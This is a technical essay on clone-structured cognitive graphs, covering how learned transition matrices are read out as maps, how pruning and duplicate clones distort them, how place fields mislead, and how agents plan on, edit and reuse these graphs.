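$$W(g,g')=\max_a\ \max_{\chi(i)=g,\ \chi(j)=g'}T_{a,i,j}.$$

One read-out keeps an edge between two places if $W$ exceeds a threshold, here 0.01. The other uses only the Viterbi path and keeps an edge if the path crosses it in more than 0.2 per cent of the steps, which is more than 20 times in a walk of 10,000 steps.

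Let $\mathcal E$ be the true set of adjacencies and $\widehat{\mathcal E}$ the set in the map. Precision is the fraction of the map's edges that are real, recall is the fraction of real edges that the map contains, and F1 combines the two:

$$P=\frac{|\widehat{\mathcal E}\cap\mathcal E|}{|\widehat{\mathcal E}|},\qquad R=\frac{|\widehat{\mathcal E}\cap\mathcal E|}{|\mathcal E|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

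Recall was 1.00 in every case, so the differences come entirely from false edges.

| Environment | Places | Precision (F1), all transitions above 0.01 | Precision (F1), Viterbi path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 room with four digits | 16 | 0.44 (0.62) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| 5 × 5 maze with corridors | 19 | 0.24 (0.39) | 0.95 (0.98) |
| 6 × 6 room, uniform interior | 36 | 0.27 (0.42) | 0.95 (0.98) |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 0.16 (0.27) | 1.00 (1.00) |

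The four-by-four room has 24 pairs of neighbouring cells, so a precision of 0.44 means the projected map has about 55 edges, 31 of them false. Its perfect recall means little, because joining every cell to every other would also give a recall of 1.00, with a precision of 0.20. In the two overlapping rooms, the projected map has roughly 800 false edges and only 152 real ones, so a layout algorithm would have little chance of producing anything like a floor plan from it.

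Part of the problem is the maximum in the formula for $W$. If each place has 1.7 clones on average, about twelve different probabilities connect one place to another across the four actions, and any one of them can create an edge. The threshold is also very low. Nikzad and colleagues define a range from 0.01 to 0.3, but compare the read-outs only at 0.01. A higher threshold might close some of the gap even without the Viterbi path.

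Nikzad and colleagues report that the Viterbi-path cutoff can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent without loss of recall. They call it adaptive because it scales with the length of the walk, but it doesn't scale with the size of the map. With four equally likely moves, a random walk in a room of $V$ cells spends on average $1/(2V)$ of its steps crossing between any given pair of neighbours. For 87 cells, that is about 57 crossings in 10,000 steps, fewer than the "hundreds" they mention. For 250 cells, the average is 20, exactly the cutoff, so many real adjacencies would disappear from the map however long the agent walked.

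All of these scores depend on the true locations, which Nikzad and colleagues withhold during training but use afterwards to assign states to places and count the false edges. Someone inspecting a model of an unknown environment would not have those locations. They could still decode a walk, count the transitions between states and drop the rare ones. But this would give them a graph of clones, including duplicates, and they could not measure its precision or check that 0.2 per cent was a sensible cutoff.

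### What a pruned picture leaves out

Suppose a door in one of these rooms is usually locked, and the agent gets through it only ten times in 10,000 steps. That is below the cutoff, so the map shows a solid wall. Nikzad and colleagues describe the weak edges as decoding noise, which is probably right for a static grid where every real move is common. In a less regular environment, a low count could mean either a door that seldom opens or a decoding error. Someone checking a world model for unexpected connections would especially want to see such edges. The transition is still in the matrix, but they would have to know where to look for it.

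Pruning can also remove states that do not stand for places. The model of Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. At each step, a bottleneck in the model reduces the history of observations and actions to one of 1,000 discrete codes, which serve as the nodes of the map. Many of these codes are rare and occur early in a walk, before the agent has worked out where it is. More frequent codes replace them later in the walk. The read-out drops transitions with low counts and assigns the discarded codes to ones that it keeps, so the map shows where the agent can be and omits how the model represents uncertainty about its location.

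The right amount of pruning also varies with the data. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues set the ratio that determines the minimum count to 0.1 for rooms, but lowered it to 0.001 for a synthetic text dataset.

In a CSCG, transitions too weak to draw can still affect what the model does. George and colleagues trained one on four laps of a track, and its plot shows a separate clone for each position in each lap. They then lengthened the track by repeating some observations, without retraining the model. The plotted chain doesn't allow these repetitions, yet the model could still tell the laps apart. They attribute this to the pseudocount, which lets the model treat a repeated observation as noise and continue.

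Projecting states onto places loses a different kind of information. In an experiment by Raju and colleagues, the agent could face in four directions, and the model learned four clones for each location, one per heading. All four would have high purity, and the projection would merge them into a single node. It would also merge clones that represent different routes through one corridor. A high F1 score therefore means that the model contains at least the floor plan and possibly much more.

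### Different graphs with the same predictions

The state numbers are arbitrary. If a colour has twelve clones, their numbers can be rearranged in 479 million ways without changing any prediction, and two training runs will almost never number them the same way. Comparing two trained models therefore means comparing the shapes of their graphs.

A common measure is graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one graph into the other. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues divide it by the number of changes needed to build both graphs from nothing, so 0 means the graphs are identical apart from how their nodes are numbered. The calculation is slow even for small rooms, so they set a limit of 15 minutes and used the nodes' positions in the room to speed it up. This again relies on information that an inspector might lack.

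Yoo and colleagues used graph edit distance to check how reliably a CSCG recovers the six-by-eight room. They trained it from 100 random starts and compared it with a version that adds clones during training. At the highest setting of the parameter that controls how readily the adaptive version creates a clone, its number of states was closer to 48 than the standard CSCG's, but its graph edit distance was worse. A map with the right number of nodes can still have the wrong connections. The standard model's results may understate what the full procedure achieves, because it had only 100 rounds of EM, a tenth of what George and colleagues used for the room, and Yoo and colleagues do not mention Viterbi training.

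Duplicate clones are the most common reason why equally good graphs differ. In the drawing, a duplicate makes one cell look like two. Both copies have the same neighbours, so Kamada-Kawai tends to put them close together, and the grid bulges around them. George and colleagues point out that the redundant clones in their T-shaped maze are identical, so readers can mentally merge them. Without that note, a reader unfamiliar with the maze might mistake them for two places, or for two contexts that the model distinguishes for a reason.

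Two graphs can also differ because they describe different worlds. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on separate walks through two rooms of 48 cells each, which overlap in a three-by-three patch. The model merged the two copies of the patch and produced a single map of both rooms, with 87 distinct places, although it had enough clones to represent the rooms separately. The agent never walked from one room into the other during training, so two unconnected rooms that contained the same pattern would have produced the same observations. The merged map is correct because the experimenters designed the rooms to overlap, but a reader could not learn this from the plot or the training data.

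In the transformer maps, high predictive accuracy did not guarantee an accurate graph. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues trained several versions of their model on rooms of 15 by 20 cells with four colours. A version trained to predict only the next observation was right 98.94 per cent of the time, and one trained to predict the next three was right 99.06 per cent of the time. The normalised graph edit distance from the true room was 0.532 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. The first model's map merged cells whose neighbours looked the same. This created false shortcuts, because a route could enter a merged node at one cell and leave it from another on the far side of the room. If the colours were placed randomly, about 27 pairs of interior cells would match by chance in their own colour and in the colours of all four neighbours.

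A CSCG is less prone to this problem. The transformer computes each code afresh from the whole history, so merging two cells at one step doesn't harm its prediction at the next. In a CSCG, the belief about the present state has to contain all the model's information about the past. If the model merged two such cells, it would lose track of the agent's position after the next move and predict less accurately. High accuracy over long walks is therefore better evidence for the map in a CSCG than in the transformer, although it still can't rule out duplicates.

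### Merging states with identical futures

Removing duplicate states doesn't require a floor plan. Two states are duplicates if they emit the same symbol and, for every sequence of actions, give the same probabilities for everything the agent could observe afterwards. Merging them changes none of the model's predictions about observations.

Comparing rows of the matrix directly would miss many duplicates. Suppose that two brown clones are copies of each other, but one leads to green clone 5 and the other to green clone 9, which are copies too. The rows look different although the futures are the same. Computer scientists solve the same problem when they simplify finite automata, by starting with large groups and splitting them:

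1. Put all states that emit the same symbol in one group.
2. For each state and action, add up the probabilities of moving into each group, and divide by the total probability of the action in that state.
3. Split any group whose members have different results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits, then replace each group with a single node.

The two green clones start in the same group, so the brown clones get the same results and stay together unless a real difference appears. The division in step 2 matters because a CSCG also learns how often the agent chose each action, and two copies of a cell can differ in this by chance.

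When transitions are deterministic, states still grouped together after one round lead to the same next observation for every action, and those still together after three rounds lead to the same next three observations for every sequence of actions. Stopping after one round would merge cells with matching neighbours, much as the transformer did when it learned to predict only one step ahead.

After training on a finite walk, however, two copies of a state rarely have exactly equal probabilities, so someone has to choose a tolerance for the procedure. If it is too strict, duplicates survive. If it is too loose, cells in the middle of a large uniform room merge because they differ only in what happens many steps later. Nikzad and colleagues list a read-out without free parameters as an open problem, and suggest training the model to make its transitions sharper or calibrating the edges.

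Even with exact probabilities, the result would match the floor plan only if each cell led to different future observations. A closed ring of six identical cells becomes a single node with arrows back to itself, because no walk around the ring could show that there were six.

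## What the nodes stand for

In a ring of six identical cells, one node stands for all six places. A CSCG can also have several nodes for one place, none of them redundant. Both happen because training groups moments in the agent's history that have the same consequences. Whether such a group corresponds to a place depends on what the agent could observe and how it moved.

### When a location is enough

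Let $g_n$ be the agent's true location at step $n$ and $h_n$ everything it has observed and done up to that point. A model needs no more than one state per location if

$$P(\text{future}\mid h_n)=P(\text{future}\mid g_n),$$

where the future includes later observations and later actions. A random walk in a room meets this condition. The agent's present cell determines which moves are possible, how likely each one is and what the agent will see next, however it got there. A second clone for any cell of the four-colour room would therefore not improve the predictions.

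The condition can fail even if the floor plan stays the same, because a CSCG also learns $P(a_n\mid z_n)$, the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an agent always turns left at the end of a corridor if it entered from the right, and right if it entered from the left. Its location in the corridor is then not enough to predict its next move. Training can improve the prediction by using two clones for each cell of the corridor, one for each side of entry, so an agent with fixed habits can end up with a different graph from one that wanders through the same building.

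### Merging two rooms at a shared patch

George and colleagues' experiment with two overlapping rooms shows how a node can cover experiences from separate episodes. Each eight-by-six room has 15 different observations, and the agent took 10,000 random steps in each room. The rooms share a patch, and the first room also contains a decoy elsewhere that looks identical to it. The model merged the two records of the shared patch but kept the decoy separate, in its correct position in the first room.

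If the first room extends up and to the left of the shared patch, and the second room down and to the right, the agent can leave the patch only by going up or left in the first room and only by going down or right in the second. The same move never leads to different places in the two records, so nine clones can serve for both. But going down or right from the decoy, wherever it lies, leads to other cells of the first room. If the same nine clones also covered the decoy, the same move from the same clone would sometimes lead into the first room and sometimes into the second, making the predictions less accurate.

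Raju and colleagues extended the experiment to four rooms that overlap in a ring. Their model joined the rooms into a complete ring and could find the shorter way around between two segments, although no training walk had connected those segments. Nikzad and colleagues report a similar result with gradient training, for three five-sided rooms with identical local observations.

The clones' activity depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is now. When an agent starts in the shared patch and stays there, the clones for the patch and for the decoy are both active, because nothing has yet distinguished the two. A step outside the patch resolves the ambiguity. If the agent later returns and repeats its original path, it sees the same colours as before, but only the clones for the shared patch are active.

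### Separate nodes for routes and laps

George and colleagues had an agent run a figure of eight through a T-shaped maze, so that its left and right loops shared a central segment. The CSCG learned separate clones for this segment, and the active clones indicate whether the agent will turn left or right. Some neurons in the rat hippocampus, called splitter cells, behave the same way.

Those clones could stand for either the route or the destination, since each route ends differently. Another maze separates these possibilities because its two routes lead to the same destination. Both routes are partly random, and they overlap in up to seven locations. After training on 5,000 paths along each route, the model had two separate chains of clones, and the two routes activated entirely different clones in the overlap. When George and colleagues sampled new paths from the model, every path stayed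 consistent with the route on which it started. The clones in the overlap can't stand for the destination, which both routes share, or for locations alone, since the overlap appears twice in the graph.

The two chains are useful only as long as the routes still differ somewhere ahead, because after the last difference a single set of clones would predict the rest equally well. This kind of splitting can also occur without a maze. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on overlapping sequences of odours, and it learned distinct paths through the part the sequences shared.

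In the lap experiment, nodes correspond even less closely to places. The track has twelve positions, but the model uses a separate clone for each position in each of the four laps. That makes 48 clones, as many as for the four-colour room. The agent receives a reward after the fourth lap. Each of the 48 moments is a different number of steps from the reward, so merging any two would make the reward harder to predict. If the agent circled the track forever without a reward, the model would need only twelve clones, and the graph would not show separate laps.

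The name "position 5, lap 3" may be too narrow for one of these clones. Raju and colleagues trained a similar model on three laps and then tested it on trials with four, where the reward came a lap later. The clones for the third lap were strongly active in both the third and fourth laps. "The last lap before the reward" is also a poor name, because it is wrong for the third lap of the longer trials. "At least two laps completed" fits both laps, but all three names are correct in the training data, so nobody could have chosen between them from that data alone.

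The same maze can also produce two different graphs if the model receives different inputs. Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Cognitive Maps*, simulate a W-shaped maze in which the agent must visit the left, central, right and central corridors in that order to collect its rewards. One CSCG receives the agent's immediate surroundings and movements, and its graph shows the three corridors. Another receives only the places where the agent completes each stage of the task and whether it finds a reward there. Its much smaller graph has two nodes for the central corridor, one for arriving from the left and one for arriving from the right. With both graphs, the agent chooses correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when leaving the central corridor, where it must remember which side it came from.

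Van de Maele and colleagues colour the nodes by corridor, which makes the smaller graph easy to read. Their main plots show only the states that are active while the agent follows the rule correctly, and a separate figure shows the complete graphs. The reduced plots therefore show the task as its designers describe it, without the states the model uses when the agent makes a mistake.

### Five rooms with the same observations

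George and colleagues also trained one CSCG on five rooms of five by five cells. Each room contains the same 25 observations, once each, in a different random arrangement. The agent moved between rooms at irregular intervals, and the training data did not indicate which room it was in or when it switched. Within a room, each observation identifies one cell, so the clones have to distinguish the rooms. Five clones per observation, or 125 in total, are enough.

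With enough training, the model formed different clones for different rooms. When George and colleagues stopped training early, many clones were still active in several rooms. Because the arrangements are random, such a clone will usually correspond to a different cell in each room. A reader could still correctly label it with its observation, but not with a single room or cell.

These results resemble remapping, the reorganisation of place-cell activity when an animal's environment changes. In the fully trained model, a change of room activates a largely new set of clones, which corresponds to global remapping. The partly trained model shows partial remapping, where some clones change and others stay active. Adding uncertainty to the fully trained model lowers the clones' activity but keeps the same ones active, like rate remapping. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the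 hippocampus* has since compared a CSCG with recordings from mice over many days of training.

A second set of environments was five mazes of different shapes, built from only six observations. These mazes resemble one another more than the rooms do, and the model took longer to settle on the right one after a switch. Until then, clones for several mazes were active. To measure the model's confidence about which environment it was in, George and colleagues totaled each clone's activity separately for each room or maze and used the totals to interpret new walks. The model had separated the environments without labels, but the experimenters needed to know which environment each walk came from to name the groups of clones.

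Context can also override what the agent observes. George and colleagues gave each observation a 20 per cent chance of being replaced and allowed for such errors in the model. The model corrected 50 of 55 wrong observations in the rooms and 46 of 54 in the mazes, without altering any correct ones. When observations are noisy, the colour of the active node may therefore differ from the colour the agent has just seen.

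### Place fields and the warning about Euclidean maps

Neuroscientists usually describe a hippocampal neuron by its place field, the locations at which it fires. Raju and colleagues compute place fields for clones in the same way. The activity of clone $i$ at step $n$ is its probability given everything up to that step, which is the forward message divided by its total over all clones:

$$r_i(n)=P(z_n=i\mid x_1,\dots,x_n,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})=\frac{\alpha_n(i)}{\sum_j\alpha_n(j)}.$$

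They record these activities over many random walks and average them at each true location $g$. If the agent is at $g$ on $N(g)$ steps, the place field is

$$F_i(g)=\frac{1}{N(g)}\sum_{n:\,g_n=g}r_i(n).$$

The true location appears only in the second formula, which the experimenter calculates and the agent never uses. The average also discards the order of events. If we ignore its weak activity in the other laps, a clone for one position on the four-lap track is fully active on one visit in four, so its place field at that position is 0.25. If the agent had no idea which lap it was on, all four clones for that position would be a quarter active on every visit, and their place fields there would also be 0.25. The plot therefore can't show whether a clone identifies a lap or reflects complete uncertainty about it.

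Raju and colleagues warn that such plots can create apparent phenomena that then call for their own explanations. In their clearest example, they trained a CSCG in a nine-by-nine room with a uniform interior and then computed place fields in a wider one. Some clones that had a single peak in the square room had two in the wider room, as neuroscientists had observed in rats. One explanation is that the neurons encode distances to the walls. But when Raju and colleagues computed the fields separately for each direction of travel, the left peak was stronger on rightward walks and the right peak on leftward walks.

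A clone in the middle of the square room becomes active after the agent has made a certain number of identical observations in a row since the last wall. In the wider room, the agent reaches that number at one place when it comes from the left and at another when it comes from the right, so a map of the clone's activity has two peaks. Dileep George, the first author of the 2021 paper, describes the same effect in an interview, *Treating space as a sequence* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022). He says that the static map loses the dynamics, and that researchers then look for a spatial mechanism to explain the two peaks. In a seminar abstract, he calls many such phenomena "purely side effects of mapping neural responses to a Euclidean space".

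This experiment can distinguish two interpretations of the clone that look the same in a plot of the original room. If the clone stood for a coordinate, its field should have kept one peak. A clone at the top-left corner, however, kept its place field in every room that Raju and colleagues tested, because the boundary there gives it a distinctive context. The name "top-left corner" therefore remains correct for that clone when the room changes size.

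Other place fields cover several locations even in the training environment. In a hairpin maze, whose corridors run back and forth, one clone was active at the corresponding point of every corridor, but only on left-to-right walks through the maze. In two identical rooms connected by a corridor, the same clones were active in both rooms. A room with a checkerboard floor produced larger place fields than one with a random pattern, because the same context recurs throughout the interior of the checkerboard room. Raju and colleagues regard enlarged and repeated fields as the same effect. In both, one clone covers several contexts that training has not separated, but the locations are adjacent in an enlarged field and far apart in a repeated one.

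Place fields also contain no information about connections. Raju and colleagues locked doors in a four-room environment and changed the model's transitions to match. The routes changed, but the place fields stayed the same.

The warning is well supported for CSCGs, because we know the model never received coordinates, but less so for animals. When two identical rooms had opposite orientations, the CSCG's place fields repeated across the rooms, but those of rats did not. Most of the repetition disappeared when Raju and colleagues retrained the model with an asymmetric connection between the rooms. Adding a head-direction signal also made the fields unique. The rats may therefore have had a sense of direction that the basic model lacks.

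### How a node gets its name

Someone reading a CSCG knows the colour of every node from the start, an advantage over someone recording from a brain. The reader still has to identify each node's context. In these experiments, the researchers could call a node "lap three" or "the corridor after the left arm" because they had designed the task and already knew the environment.

A reader without this knowledge can ask which sequences lead to a node. George and colleagues point out that inference in a CSCG is exact and works with any combination of known and unknown observations and actions. They use it to predict observations and find routes to a goal, but the same calculation can run backwards from a node. Let $p(i)$ be the share of steps that the agent spends in state $i$. In a long walk, the probability that the agent reached state $j$ from state $i$ by action $a$ is

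$$P(z_{n-1}=i,\,a_{n-1}=a\mid z_n=j)=\frac{p(i)\,T(i,a,j)}{\sum_{i'}\sum_{a'}p(i')\,T(i',a',j)}.$$

Applying this formula again to each likely predecessor goes back another step. Since every state has a fixed observation, the result is a list of sequences of observations and actions, each with a probability.

A reader who has never seen the track can work out from the graph of the four-lap task that the four nodes for observation 5 represent the same point in four repetitions of a cycle. The nodes are 5, 17, 29 and 41 steps after the start state, and the reward comes 8 steps after the last node and 20 steps after the one before it. In the maze with two routes, going back at most seven steps from a node in the shared segment leads to a part of the maze that only one route uses.

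The method is less helpful in an open room. An interior cell can have as many as 1,024 different five-move histories, and most people could not come up with a name from a list of them. The only short description that covers them all is the location, which is easier to see in the drawn graph. Raju and colleagues are right that the model responds to sequences, but for a random walk in an unchanged room, the location is still the best summary of those sequences.

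A reader naming the nodes has to compare what follows each one as well as the histories that lead to it. The agent may reach one of two duplicate nodes mostly from the left and the other mostly from the right, and a reader who looked only at these histories might mistakenly give them different names.

For a partly trained model of the five rooms, the query would return histories from several rooms for the same node. The node's colour does not show this mixture, and no single name would fit the node. But a query of the trained model describes only the contexts that the model has learned. In the experiment of Raju and colleagues, it would identify the third-lap clones as belonging to lap three. The reader would have to test the model on a longer run to discover that these clones are also active in a fourth lap.

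## Planning with, editing and reusing the graph

A CSCG agent can plan without a separately trained policy, because it can find a route by querying its transition matrix. A drawing of the graph is a pruned copy of that matrix, so a person can use it to predict the agent's route only if the planner ignores the same transitions the drawing leaves out.

### Finding a route by message passing

To plan, George and colleagues fix the agent's current clone and the goal, then infer the moves in between. The goal can be a particular clone or an observation. If it is an observation, any of its clones will do.

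Let $s$ be the current clone and $g$ the goal. The forward pass works outwards from $s$. For each state $z$, it computes $f_k(z)$, the probability of the most probable route of exactly $k$ moves from $s$ to $z$. It starts with $f_0(s)=1$ and $f_0(z)=0$ for all other states, and continues with

$$f_{k+1}(z')=\max_{z,a}\,f_k(z)\,T(z,a,z').$$

The pass stops at the first $K$ for which $f_K(g)>0$, which is the smallest number of moves that can reach the goal. The backward pass starts from $z_K=g$ and recovers the state and action behind each maximum:

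$$(z_{k-1},a_{k-1})=\arg\max_{z,a}\,f_{k-1}(z)\,T(z,a,z_k).$$

When it gets back to $s$, the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{K-1}$ are the plan.

Stopping at the first non-zero value works only if impossible moves have a probability of exactly zero. In the 48-cell room with 400 states, a pseudocount of 0.01 gives each false transition a probability of about 0.00004. A real move has a probability of about 0.23, so a real route of 12 moves between opposite corners has a probability of about 0.00000002. A planner using these probabilities would choose a direct jump to the far corner. Before planning in this room, George and colleagues removed the false transitions with Viterbi training, so the planner had the same edges as the plot. Nikzad and colleagues hide weak edges only when drawing the graph, so a planner could still use them.

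The planner also follows the graph where the graph differs from the floor plan. When George and colleagues set the reward in the four-lap task as the goal, the plan contained the moves for all four laps, although a route based on a floor plan of the track would be much shorter.

### Removing an edge

An example is a room with two rows of three cells, A, B and C above D, E and F, and one clone per cell. The agent is at A and the goal is C. The table lists the cells the forward pass can reach in exactly the given number of moves, first with all edges in place and then with the transitions between B and C set to zero in both directions.

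| Moves | All edges | Without B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B, D | B, D |
| 2 | A, C, E | A, E |
| 3 | | B, D, F |
| 4 | | A, C, E |

With all edges in place, the plan is to move right twice. Removing the edge between B and C puts the goal four moves away. The backward pass then goes from C to F to E, and reaches A through either B or D.

Someone looking at the edited drawing can predict a detour of four moves that ends with E, F and C, but not whether the first move goes to B or D. Suppose that during training the agent chose evenly among the available moves. The route through D then has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{24}$, and the route through B has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{36}$, because B originally had three exits. The planner therefore goes through D. If the person who deletes the edge also rescales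 B's remaining probabilities to sum to one, the two routes tie.

In simulations, the agent usually discovers an obstacle by running into it. George and colleagues had an agent plan a route without knowing that something blocked it. When a move failed, the agent planned again from where it stood and found a way around the obstacle. Raju and colleagues describe the same procedure, though they handled locked doors by changing the graph directly.

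In a CSCG, a new wall changes only a few entries of the transition matrix. George and colleagues contrast this with the successor representation, another model of the hippocampus, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each location under its current policy. A new wall can change many of these expectations, so the agent has to recompute the whole representation before it can plan around the wall.

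### Keeping the transitions in a new room

The graph can also be useful in a room that the agent has never seen. George and colleagues trained a CSCG in one room of 48 cells, then moved the agent to a second room with the same layout but different observations. They kept the transitions, cleared the emission probabilities and let EM learn new ones. If $\gamma_n(z)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $z$ at step $n$, given the whole walk, the update is

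$$e_{\text{new}}(z,x)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,x_n=x}\gamma_n(z)}{\sum_n\gamma_n(z)}.$$

The model had only 20 pairs of actions and observations from the second room, collected on a walk along its edge. George and colleagues asked it for the shortest way back to the start. It returned the correct moves, which led through cells the agent had not visited, though it could not predict what the agent would see there. When they blocked this route, it found the best alternative. Decoding the walk gave the same hidden states as it would have in the first room.

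Twenty steps can be enough because the moves help to locate the agent. An agent that takes seven steps in one direction along a room eight cells long must have started at one end. This works only if the actions have the same meaning in both rooms. When the agent walked randomly instead of along the edge, the model learned the second room completely once the agent had visited every cell, and EM then needed only one or two rounds.

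The drawing of the first room becomes a drawing of the second, with new colours on the nodes, but many of its edges are now assumptions. The agent has walked only the perimeter of the second room, so it has no evidence about the interior. A wall there would not appear in the drawing until the agent ran into it and someone updated the graph.

### Graph schemas

*Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* develops this kind of transfer into a general method. A trained model consists of transitions $T$, a clone structure $C$ that specifies which states share an observation, and emissions $E$ that specify what each observation is. A schema is either $T$ alone or $T$ and $C$. If the schema includes $C$, two cells that had the same colour in the old room must also share a colour in the new one, though it may be a different colour.

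The first test was the Memory & Planning Game, in which an agent collects rewards on a four-by-four grid of symbols. Every cell has a different symbol, and the symbols change places after each episode of 100 steps. Guntupalli and colleagues' agent learned the grid perfectly in nine episodes. After that, it only had to find out where the symbols were in each new episode. It collected 26.4 rewards per episode, about as many as the Episodic Planning Network, a reinforcement-learning agent that needed more than ten million episodes of training.

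However, the CSCG agent collected its 26.4 rewards with the help of a fixed sequence of moves that the researchers had programmed to cover the whole grid. When it explored at random using the same graph, it collected only 17.3.

One-Shot StreetLearn, a navigation task in city streets, has a new map in every episode, so there is no schema to reuse. The agent first tried every action from every observation it came across, then learned a graph and planned on it. After that, it reached each goal in 4.8 steps on average, which matches the optimum. But its total reward was lower than the Episodic Planning Network's (21.7 against 28.7) because of the time it spent exploring.

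Neither of these tasks has aliased observations, so Guntupalli and colleagues also tested whether an agent can recognise which of several known layouts it is in when many places look alike. For each stored schema, they learned new emissions from the agent's walk and then calculated the probability of the walk. They chose the schema that gave the highest probability as the match.

With five two-dimensional layouts, including a cylinder and a torus, in three sizes each, this method found the right schema within 95 steps, compared with up to 255 without the clone structure. In six simulated 3D rooms with new colours and lighting, it found the right schema within about 2,000 steps, whereas learning such a room from scratch took at least 50,000.

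A model can also combine schemas. Guntupalli and colleagues built an environment from four of the six 3D rooms. They started with a matrix that contained all six schemas and possible connections between them, then used EM to find which of these the data supported. After 10,000 steps, the model recovered the environment perfectly, while a model without schemas was still clearly worse after 30,000. The researchers specified the possible exits and entrances, and they constructed the six schemas exactly instead of learning them. The walk also used the agent's true position to find unexplored transitions. The experiment therefore shows how much good schemas help, but not that an agent could acquire them unaided.

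The schema doesn't have to fit the room exactly. In rooms of a different size or shape, the agent still got close to its goal by replanning whenever a plan failed, although it needed more attempts as the mismatch grew. To make this work, Guntupalli and colleagues had to add a small probability that each action leaves the agent in the same state. This lets the agent take two real steps while the model advances by one node, as it may need to in a room longer than the schema. Without this change, the agent never reached the goal in the larger rooms. A drawing of the original schema would omit these self-transitions and show the wrong route length.

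### Sixteen rooms in four groups

Larger graphs can be hard to read or search node by node. George and colleagues used community detection, the kind of grouping that Infomap performs, to produce a coarser map. They first tried it on a small graph with three groups, where many nodes had the same observation. It found the correct groups in the transitions of a trained CSCG but failed on a successor representation built from the observations, because nodes from different groups looked the same in that representation.

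They then built a maze of sixteen rooms in a four-by-four grid. Each cell in a room had a number from 1 to 12, drawn at random with repetition, and every passage between rooms had the number 13. The rooms formed four larger groups, so the maze had three levels. No single observation could identify a room or a position in it. The CSCG had 40 clones for each observation and learned to predict perfectly.

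Community detection then recovered the hierarchy. The first round split some rooms into two or three groups, but no group included cells from more than one room. A second round, run on the graph of these groups, found the four larger groups of rooms.

To plan in this maze, George and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, from a separate software library. They first used it to find a route on the coarse map, then to find a detailed route through only the rooms on that route. They report 25 per cent fewer steps on average than with a search of the full maze. They may be counting steps of the search, since the routes themselves can't be shorter than the shortest path in the full graph. Excluding most rooms in advance reduces the search, but the planner could then miss a shorter route through an excluded room.

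### Agents that look before they choose

Two agents with good maps of the same maze can behave differently. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* compares two planners for CSCGs. The greedy planner looks for a path to the goal from the places where the agent might be. The active-inference planner also values information about where the agent is. It prefers a course of action $\pi$ with a low expected free energy,

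$$G(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau}\bigl(\text{expected information gain}+\text{expected preference}\bigr)_{\tau,\pi},$$

where $\tau$ runs over future steps. The information gain is the expected change in the agent's belief about its state after the next observation. States closer to the goal have a higher preference.

The active-inference planner needs a slightly different graph. The researchers removed states that the model almost never enters and added one state that represents the result of every impossible move. They gave this state a very low preference so that the agent would avoid such moves. Each agent had 400 trials of up to 25 steps in each of three environments. The step counts include only successful trials.

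| Environment | Greedy planner: steps (success) | Active inference: steps (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Open room with distinctive corners | no significant difference (100%) | no significant difference (100%) |
| Maze with red and white tiles and one green goal | 10.92 (98.5%) | 7.92 (100%) |
| T-maze with a cue behind the agent | 4.5 (56.75%) | 5 (100%) |

In the T-maze, the reward is behind one of two doors, and going through either door ends the trial. A coloured cue behind the agent shows which door has the reward. The active-inference agent turned to look at the cue before choosing, while the greedy agent usually picked a door without looking. A reader could see from the graph that the cue distinguishes two situations, but would need to know which planner the agent uses to predict whether it would look.

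Goals can also be stored outside the map. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulate a maze with 105 locations and six tile colours. The agent must visit four goals in a fixed, repeating order. The goals move to new locations in each of 40 blocks of 10,000 steps. A CSCG trained in advance represents the maze, and a second, more abstract model represents the order of the goals. A table called the grounding likelihood links the two models by giving the probable location of each goal. In a new block, the agent can keep both models and only has to relearn the table.

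An agent with a schema, which learned the order during the task, needed 80.5 fewer steps per cycle (95 per cent confidence interval 55.5 to 106) than an agent without a schema that had trained on half of the blocks. An agent without a schema that had trained on all 40 blocks did about as well as the schema agent, but failed to settle on a solution in three of them. The agents without a schema learned a separate cycle of goals for each block, so a person also has much less to read when the agent uses a schema.

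In a harder version, the agent visits A, B, C and then B again, and must remember at B whether it came from A or C. Van de Maele and colleagues gave each observation in the abstract model two clones instead of one, which saved about 13 steps per cycle.

The CSCG of the maze shows where the agent can go but not where it is heading. One can look up the goals in the grounding likelihood, which is also explicit, but the agent's behaviour still depends on how strictly it follows that table. With one parameter set high, an agent that already knew the order went from D back to A by the shortest path in every block. At lower settings it explored more, and Van de Maele and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the schema on this test.

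### What an edit can guarantee

The planner uses the transition matrix, so a person can predict what an edit to the matrix will do. If someone deletes a transition, no plan will include it, and the agent will take a detour if there is one. This isn't guaranteed for a map decoded from another kind of network after training, because the network doesn't compute with that map. Deleting an edge from the map leaves the network's weights and predictions unchanged. A separate planner that searched the edited map would take the detour, but that would be evidence about the planner, not the network.

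Making such an edit requires finding every transition that the drawn edge represents. If B and C each have two duplicate clones, one line between them in a floor plan can stand for eight transitions, four in each direction, and deleting only seven still leaves a way through.

The edit can also affect how the model tracks the agent's position, because tracking uses the same matrix as planning. Suppose someone deletes the edge between B and C although there is no wall, and the agent crosses there while exploring. If no other route through the hidden states fits the observations, the model assigns the walk a probability of zero and can no longer infer where the agent is. A pseudocount would prevent this, but further training with one would also bring back the deleted edge.

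These guarantees apply only to an agent whose planner relies on the graph. Nikzad and colleagues leave connecting the graph to a planner or a reinforcement-learning system for future work. They also note that a clone graph over fixed places isn't designed to track objects that move or appear. A reader could not tell from such a graph whether the agent would stop for someone standing in a doorway.

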